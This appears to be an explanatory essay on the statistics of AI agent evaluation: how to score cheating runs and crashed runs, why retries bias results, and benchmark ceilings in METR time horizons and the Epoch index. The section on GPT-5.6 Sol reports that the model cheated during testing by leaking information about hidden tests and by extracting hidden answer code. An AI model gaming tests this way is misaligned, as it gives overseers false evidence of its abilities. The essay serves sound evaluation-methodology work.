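Graded scores can still help estimate a success rate at a fixed threshold, especially when successes are rare. In the RE-Bench example, a model with a mean of 0.5 passes 0.6% of the time, so 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing no successes. A normal distribution fitted to the 20 scores would give an estimate above zero. But that estimate depends on the shape of the upper tail, where the evaluator has no data. If the model occasionally finds a much better method than usual, the true success rate could be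 many times higher than the estimate.

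## Runs discarded or rescored: GPT-5.6 Sol and infrastructure failures

When a model cheats or a server crashes during a run, the evaluator can count the run as a failure or a success, discard it, or repeat it.

In June 2026, this choice changed one result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, on the 228-task suite METR uses to estimate time horizons, and calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

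| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs in its time-horizon evaluations. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other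 public model it had tested in the same harness, though it thinks the prompt and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. METR still believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. This is a reason to doubt the 270-hour figure, but a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

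### What discarding assumes

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

The 40% figure is correct if the question is how often the model solves a task honestly under this protocol. A customer who wants working software and gets code that only fools the tests would call that a failure. But for someone who wants to know what the model could do if it didn't cheat, the 30 cheats are missing results. If a share $r$ of them would have succeeded as honest attempts, the answer is $(40+30r)/100$. Discarding gives this answer only if $r$ is 57%, the same success rate as in the other 70 runs. In general, the error from discarding is

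$$\text{share discarded}\times(\text{success rate of the rest}-r).$$

$r$ would be low for a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, and high for one that cheats because cheating is quicker, on tasks it could have solved anyway. If $r$ is 10%, the correct figure is 43%, and discarding the cheating runs overstates it by 14 points. If $r$ is 90%, the correct figure is 67%, and discarding them understates it by 10 points. The best way to estimate $r$ is from the model's honest runs of the same tasks, but Sol had none for several of the long tasks.

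### Why cheating on long tasks matters more

The same 30 runs can change a time horizon far more than they change a success rate. Suppose an evaluator has only one-hour and 16-hour tasks, with 100 runs at each length, and draws METR's curve through the two success rates.

In the first case, the model succeeds in 85% of the one-hour runs, and the 16-hour runs are the 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 cheats from the previous example. In the second case, the model cheats on the one-hour tasks instead. Those runs are 60 honest successes, 10 honest failures and 30 cheats, and the model honestly succeeds in 40% of the 16-hour runs.

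| Treatment of cheats | 50% horizon, cheats on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon, cheats on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Discarded | 28 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Successes | 226 hours | 10.4 hours |

When the cheats are on the long tasks and count as successes, the success rate is still 70% at 16 hours, and the curve is nearly flat, so it reaches 50% only at a length far beyond any task in the test. When the cheats are on the short tasks, the horizon stays between the two tested lengths, where the data limit how far it can move.

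METR's three figures for Sol follow much the same pattern as the first column. METR's suite has few long tasks, so rescoring some of them can substantially change the curve for long tasks.

### Reporting both extremes

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess what the disputed runs would have done can report both extremes. If $s$ of $n$ runs succeeded and $m$ have no usable result, the success rate with all results known would be somewhere between

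$$\frac{s}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+m}{n}.$$

In the 100-run example, the bounds are 40% and 70%. More runs would reduce the sampling error in each bound, but the bounds would stay 30 points apart as long as the model cheated in 30% of runs.

These bounds assume that the evaluator has found all the cheating, but they assume nothing about the disputed runs. An undetected cheat counts as an honest success, so the correct figure could be below 40%. A false alarm doesn't invalidate the bounds, because they already allow for the flagged run being either a success or a failure.

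The two extremes are also not strict bounds on a time horizon. Barry found with Claude Opus 4.6 that turning failures on very short tasks into successes can make the fitted curve steeper and shorten the 50% horizon. Counting Sol's cheats as failures on short tasks and successes on long ones might therefore give a longer horizon than counting them all as successes. If the evaluator fixes the curve's slope in advance, turning a failure into a success can only lengthen the horizon, so the two extremes are strict bounds.

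The same bounds apply to runs lost to technical faults. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, 11 of 2,073 runs in the additional experiments had no score, so the bounds on an overall success rate would be about half a percentage point apart. By contrast, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, because of infrastructure errors. If 60% of the remaining runs had passed, the bounds would be 44% and 71%.

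Readers can't calculate bounds on a model's success rate if they don't know how many runs are missing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute's newest simulated network in all 12 attempts and that GPT-6 Astra "solved every run it finished". If GPT-6 Astra had finished 9 of 12 runs, for example, its success rate across all 12 could be anything from 75% to 100%.

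Technical faults often have little to do with the model, which makes discarding easier to defend than it is for cheating. But a longer run has more time in which to hit a fault, and longer runs tend to be on harder tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on short tasks and 30% on long ones, and faults destroy 5% of the short runs and 45% of the long runs at random. With equal numbers of each, the correct average is 60%, but pooling the surviving runs gives 68% because fewer of them are on long tasks. Averaging within each task first, and then over the tasks, gives 60% again. This works only if every task has at least one surviving run and faults don't favor successes or failures within a task. (A Kaplan–Meier estimate can also use the part of a lost run that took place before the fault.)

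### When a crash is partly the agent's doing

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that crashes can depend on what the agent does. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

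Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic gives error rates.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no significant difference (p = 0.40) |
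| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount removed almost two thirds of the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Discarding them would therefore have inflated the score. If a model scores 60% with crashes counted as failures, discarding 5.8% of the runs raises its score to 63.7%, even if none of them would have succeeded.

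Extra resources changed the task once they exceeded three times the recommended amount. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that agents could now use because they had more memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

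In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models avoid this by writing the mathematics from scratch. A score under a tight limit partly measures how efficiently an agent uses memory, so it does not measure quite the same thing as a score without a limit.

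The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times at each memory setting, and increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. Scores at the two levels should differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that puts the upper limit at about three times the recommended amount. This is a sensible compromise, but resources may still affect scores even when the difference is within the noise. Scores varied by almost 2 points across the moderate settings, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

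### Which runs to repeat

Repeating a lost run has the same effect on a task's average result as discarding it, since both assume that the lost run was as likely to succeed as a new one. But repeating it keeps the full number of attempts for every task. Either method can bias the average if the fault had something to do with the agent.

Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, a paper on training agents, repeat an attempt only if an infrastructure fault invalidated it. They use the same task, model version and random seed, and record every retry. *Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle several jobs at once, has a similar rule and also forbids the evaluator from picking the best of several valid attempts. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain computer systems, allows unscored retries only for faults that occur before the agent starts work. *Group of Skills*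 (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from its averages.

| Source | What stays a failure | If no valid score is available |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | mistakes, refusals, exhausted budgets | the evaluation is incomplete |
| *Async-RBench* | wrong results, exhausted budgets | no score, with the number of included runs reported |
| *InfraBench* | failed checks, including damage the agent caused | zero |
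| *Group of Skills* | failed tasks, agent timeouts | left out of the average |

The last column matters most when the agent can cause the fault. An agent that repairs networks might cut off the machine it is working on. If it then got a new attempt, breaking the environment would be better for its score than giving a wrong answer, so InfraBench is right to give a zero in that kind of test. A zero would be unfair if the evaluator's own server had failed.

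All four sources treat an exhausted budget or a timeout as a valid result. Discarding timeouts would raise the weakest agents' scores most. *Benchmarks as Software* found that these agents' runs end in timeouts more often than in wrong answers. For example, an agent with 10 passes, 20 wrong answers and 70 timeouts would see its pass rate rise from 10% to 33%. Counting every timeout as a failure would also introduce a small error, because *Benchmarks as Software* grades whatever a timed-out agent has left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass.

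### The bias from repeating only failures

If an evaluator repeats every failed run once and keeps the second result, the score is pass@2, and a task with a 40% success rate scores 64%.

A milder form of the same bias can occur even when the faults are real. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed, and a brief network interruption affects 10% of runs without changing any of their results. An evaluator who reads only the logs of failed runs will find the interruption in 6 of the 60 failures and repeat those six. On average 2.4 of them will succeed, which raises the score from 40% to 42.4%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to check successful runs for faults too, and void the affected ones on the same grounds.

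*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) audited all 1,910 exchanges with a simulated user and found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The study excluded a run for such an error only if the error could have changed a criterion that the run had failed, so runs that succeeded because of an error stayed in. Without these exclusions, no agent's completion or trust rate would have changed by more than 0.8 points, so the bias from this one-sided rule matters only when comparing agents with nearly equal scores.

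*ETA* (2026), a paper on agents that control robots, requires evaluators to fix the exclusion rules and the denominator before they see any results. When it compares two versions of a system on the same task and one run may be invalid, it discards both runs so that the two versions are compared on the same set of tasks.

Evaluators need similar care when they fix a loophole that a model has used to cheat. Suppose the model in the 100-run example cheats only when it is stuck, so its honest success rate would be 40%. If the evaluator closes the loophole and repeats only the 30 cheating runs, about 12 of them will succeed, and the score will be 52%. This is too high because the 30 honest failures weren't repeated as well. Repeating all 100 runs gives the correct 40% on average.

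## Models stronger than the hardest tasks: ceilings in METR's suite and the Epoch index

METR distrusted its 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol partly because none of its tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours. Every task suite has such a ceiling. Models above it solve nearly every task, so their scores don't measure how far their ability exceeds what the tasks require.

### What a perfect record can show

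On METR's curve, a model's predicted success rate at any task length rises with its 50% horizon. If the model passes every attempt, the likelihood is the product of these predicted rates, so it also rises with the horizon and has no maximum. A horizon of 1,000 hours fits the results better than one of 100 hours, and a million hours fits better still. The results can therefore rule out short horizons but can't set an upper limit.

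Suppose a suite's longest tasks are five that take 16 hours each, and a model passes all of them. A model with a 50% success rate at that length would pass all five only 3% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the tested model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. Four tasks would not be enough, because a model with a 50% success rate would pass all four 6% of the time. Repeating the four tasks would help little, since attempts at the same task mostly have the same result.

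Adding more tasks of the same length can raise the lower bound on the 50% horizon, but only if we assume a slope for the curve relating success to task length. Ten passes on ten different 16-hour tasks imply a success rate of at least 74% at 16 hours. The 50% horizon is then at least 46 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 1, and at least 92 hours if it is 0.6. The suite has no tasks longer than these that could show which slope is right.

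A horizon known only to exceed some limit is right-censored, and a trend fit should treat it that way. Suppose five models come out four months apart with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If an evaluator records the last two as 16 hours, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of eight months instead of four. Leaving out the models above the limit can also bias the trend, because which models exceed it depends partly on chance. A censored regression keeps these models and uses the probability that each one's horizon is above 16 hours in the likelihood.

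### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the ceiling but still below it. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it (a factor of 5.5 versus 2.4) because METR had many tasks that Opus 4.6 could solve and few that it couldn't. Lee points out that METR needs both kinds to bracket a model's ability. He writes that without enough hard tasks, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

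In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time, but only four (21%) reliably. A suite reaches its ceiling much sooner on pass@k, which requires only one success per task, than on pass^k, which requires consistent success. This supports Marcus's argument that a stricter threshold leaves more room for improvement.

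With so few long tasks, a handful of them can determine the result. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, which include all five from RE-Bench, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.5 had room to improve on only six of the public tasks. Both models failed every attempt at one of the six, and the table shows their success rates on the other five.

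| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Programming-contest problems in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling laws for small models (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

Removing the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks leaves even fewer tasks near Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, and the model had passed nearly all its attempts at them. METR thinks these high scores are legitimate because the tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. If so, the 12-hour estimate partly depends on how many optimisation problems METR happened to include.

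Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling in May, with a METR horizon of at least 16 hours. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's warning that measurements at the upper edge of its range are noisy. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would be only a third longer than Opus 4.6's, but the results are equally compatible with a much larger gain.

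### How longer tasks change the estimates

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. METR notes in its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it must build much longer ones. In January, it had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next table uses METR's figures to show what happened to the horizons of four models.

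| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |

The extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, as METR intended, lowering its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But they also changed the measured gaps between models. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 grew from 4.7 doublings on the old suite to 5.9 on the new one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

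METR also moved to new evaluation software at the same time, but found that this explained little of the change. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it says the update showed the importance of defining the set of tasks it wants to measure. An evaluator who raises the ceiling should therefore rerun the older models on the new suite, because a change in the tasks could otherwise look like a change in the rate of progress.

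### The November 2026 update

METR raised the ceiling again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The rest of the title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

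*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the work-week estimate means 40 hours and is a 50% horizon like METR's earlier figures, it is 2.5 times the lower bound for Mythos Preview.

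The new result agrees with METR's earlier finding that horizons grow exponentially, but doesn't show that growth has sped up. Faisal and Newsroom America compare it with a doubling time of about four months on the original chart. The original paper's figure was about seven months, and the shorter figures came later, from more recent models. In METR's January data, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is between the last two, so whether it means faster or slower progress depends on the period it covers.

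The update also suggests that METR's two highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours and over 270 hours, were too high, because Astra is a later and apparently stronger model with an estimated horizon of about 40 hours. However, the two suites may not be directly comparable.

Measuring how long humans take on longer tasks would mean paying several people to spend weeks on each one. That would be very expensive, so evaluators have to estimate more of the lengths. If the estimates for the new tasks are as noisy as those in the January suite, about one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four. A task listed at 40 hours could then take 10 hours or 160. The new tasks could also contain another unnoticed flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with any horizon, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

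Adding longer tasks to a suite also does not make its tasks more like ordinary work. The METR employee notes that agents have completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a browser or a C compiler, with results that were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, success rates were below 50% even for tasks of two to four hours. At these lengths, the type of task may matter more than its length, so two suites with the same range of lengths could give very different horizons.

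The difference can be large on METR's tasks for testing judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design task has the opposite problem to a saturated suite. If every model scores zero, the evaluator gets only an upper bound on success and can't rank the models. Even if one model produced 30 useless designs in 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be anywhere from 0 to about 10%. METR's November tests include one kind of task on which models are handling week-long work and another on which they have not yet succeeded, so an average of the two would not describe performance on either.

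### Placing benchmarks on one scale

Another remedy is to combine many benchmarks, so that when models saturate one, harder ones can still tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does this with an item-response model that treats each benchmark as an item. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

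$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Solving the formula for capability turns an observed score $s$ into an estimate:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

At a score of 100% the estimate is infinite, and at 0% it is minus infinity. Scores close to either end give finite but imprecise estimates, because the curve is nearly flat there. The table shows the random error for a benchmark of 100 equally hard questions with a slope of 1.

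| Expected score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 0.25 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 points | 3.2 |

As a model approaches the ceiling, its score varies less from test to test, but the estimate of its capability becomes less precise. Measuring capability equally well takes about 25 times as many questions when a model scores 99% or 1% as when it scores 50%. Errors in the answer key also cap the estimate. If the key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a perfect model scores 98%, and the formula places it only 3.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however strong it is.

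Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, which gives A a capability of 0. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, for a capability of 2, and 12% on a hard benchmark. The hard benchmark therefore has a difficulty of 4. If model C scores 50% on it, C's capability is also 4. C should score 98% on the easy benchmark, where it would be hard to distinguish from any stronger model.

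This chain assumes that the same capability determines the scores on both benchmarks. If B's developer had trained it specifically for the kind of problem in the hard benchmark, B might have scored 27% instead of 12%. The fit would then give that benchmark a difficulty of 3, and the estimated capability of C and every other model tested only on it would fall by one unit. Using many linking models reduces this error if they have different strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't help if all developers train for the same benchmarks, or if they publish only their best results.

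The chain also assumes that scores come from comparable protocols. With a slope of 1, Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, would put it 0.5 and 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, respectively.

An index of this kind raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Once the strongest model solves nearly everything in every benchmark, the index can give only a lower bound on that model's capability. Even before then, the model's position may depend on the one or two benchmarks it hasn't saturated.

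### From index points to time horizons

The Epoch index is a useful check on METR's chart when the suite is close to its ceiling. Marcus cites a graph by Naam that shows Mythos Preview not far from the existing ECI trend. This is some evidence that Mythos was not the sudden jump that many readers saw in METR's chart. However, a broad index would also dilute a real jump confined to programming.

Among the models that METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch AI finds the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. That converts to a doubling time of 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which converts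 to 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's update. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons.

The same kind of conversion can produce horizons longer than any task METR had used. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, similar to the work week reported for METR's new suite. But Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons converted from the ECI are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For OpenAI, the converted horizon is about nine hours, compared with 16 minutes on the internal tasks. Combining benchmarks can't remove this difference if they all have the clear instructions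 and automatic grading that real research tasks often lack.

Claims about acceleration depend more on the scale than rankings do. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Comparing those rates requires a unit at the top of the scale to represent the same gain in capability as a unit lower down, which depends on the slopes of the hardest benchmarks. If models improve from 12% to 50% on a benchmark, they gain two units if its slope is 1 and four if it is 0.5. Few models score in the informative range of a new, hard benchmark, so its slope is uncertain at first. An error in the slope could create an apparent doubling in the rate of progress or hide a real one, even if the models are ranked correctly.

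### Clues in tasks already solved

Building harder tests takes time, and models can saturate them quickly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs and several other institutions, cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of saturation. The study examines whether the way a model solves easy tasks can reveal how well it would do on hard ones. Two models that reach the right answer may differ in how directly they get there, which tools they use and how they recover from mistakes.

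The researchers simulated saturation with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and tried to predict the capabilities of eight newer ones. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods saw only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions. The researchers used an item-response model to measure the newer models' true capabilities on the remaining questions.

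The baseline used only benchmark scores. Every answer available to it was correct, so it could not distinguish the models and assigned each one the average capability of the reference models. The table shows the errors for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline's error is derived from the reported 5.27-fold improvement.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1.37 |
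| Text embedding of the transcript | 1.01 |
| Language model scores one transcript at a time | 1.01 |
| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Language model compares two transcripts | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs of transcripts reduced the typical error from about 1.2 units to 0.5. It was the only method that did significantly better than the baseline in the study's main statistical test.

But the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than those of the previous half-year. If the newer models were all one unit stronger, that alone would account for 1.0 of the baseline's error of 1.37. An evaluator could remove much of that error by adding the usual half-yearly gain, without reading any transcripts. Pairwise comparison's advantage over the other three methods is better evidence that it finds something useful, since those methods could use the same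 reference models and did much worse.

The method was also unreliable over time. The researchers repeated the test for five half-year periods in both mathematics and science, and pairwise comparison failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases, including mathematics in early 2026. In early 2025, pairwise comparison underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked through problems in a way that the reference models didn't. Comparison with older models is least trustworthy for new kinds of models, which are the ones an evaluator would most want to measure.

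Without access to the model's reasoning, the squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the tool calls raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. Companies with closed models often withhold the full reasoning, so the researchers mainly used open-weight reasoning models, whose transcripts are complete. An outside evaluator would have less information about a model like Astra or Mythos Preview. For now, transcripts can help rank models that have saturated the same test, but measuring how far apart those models are still requires harder tasks.
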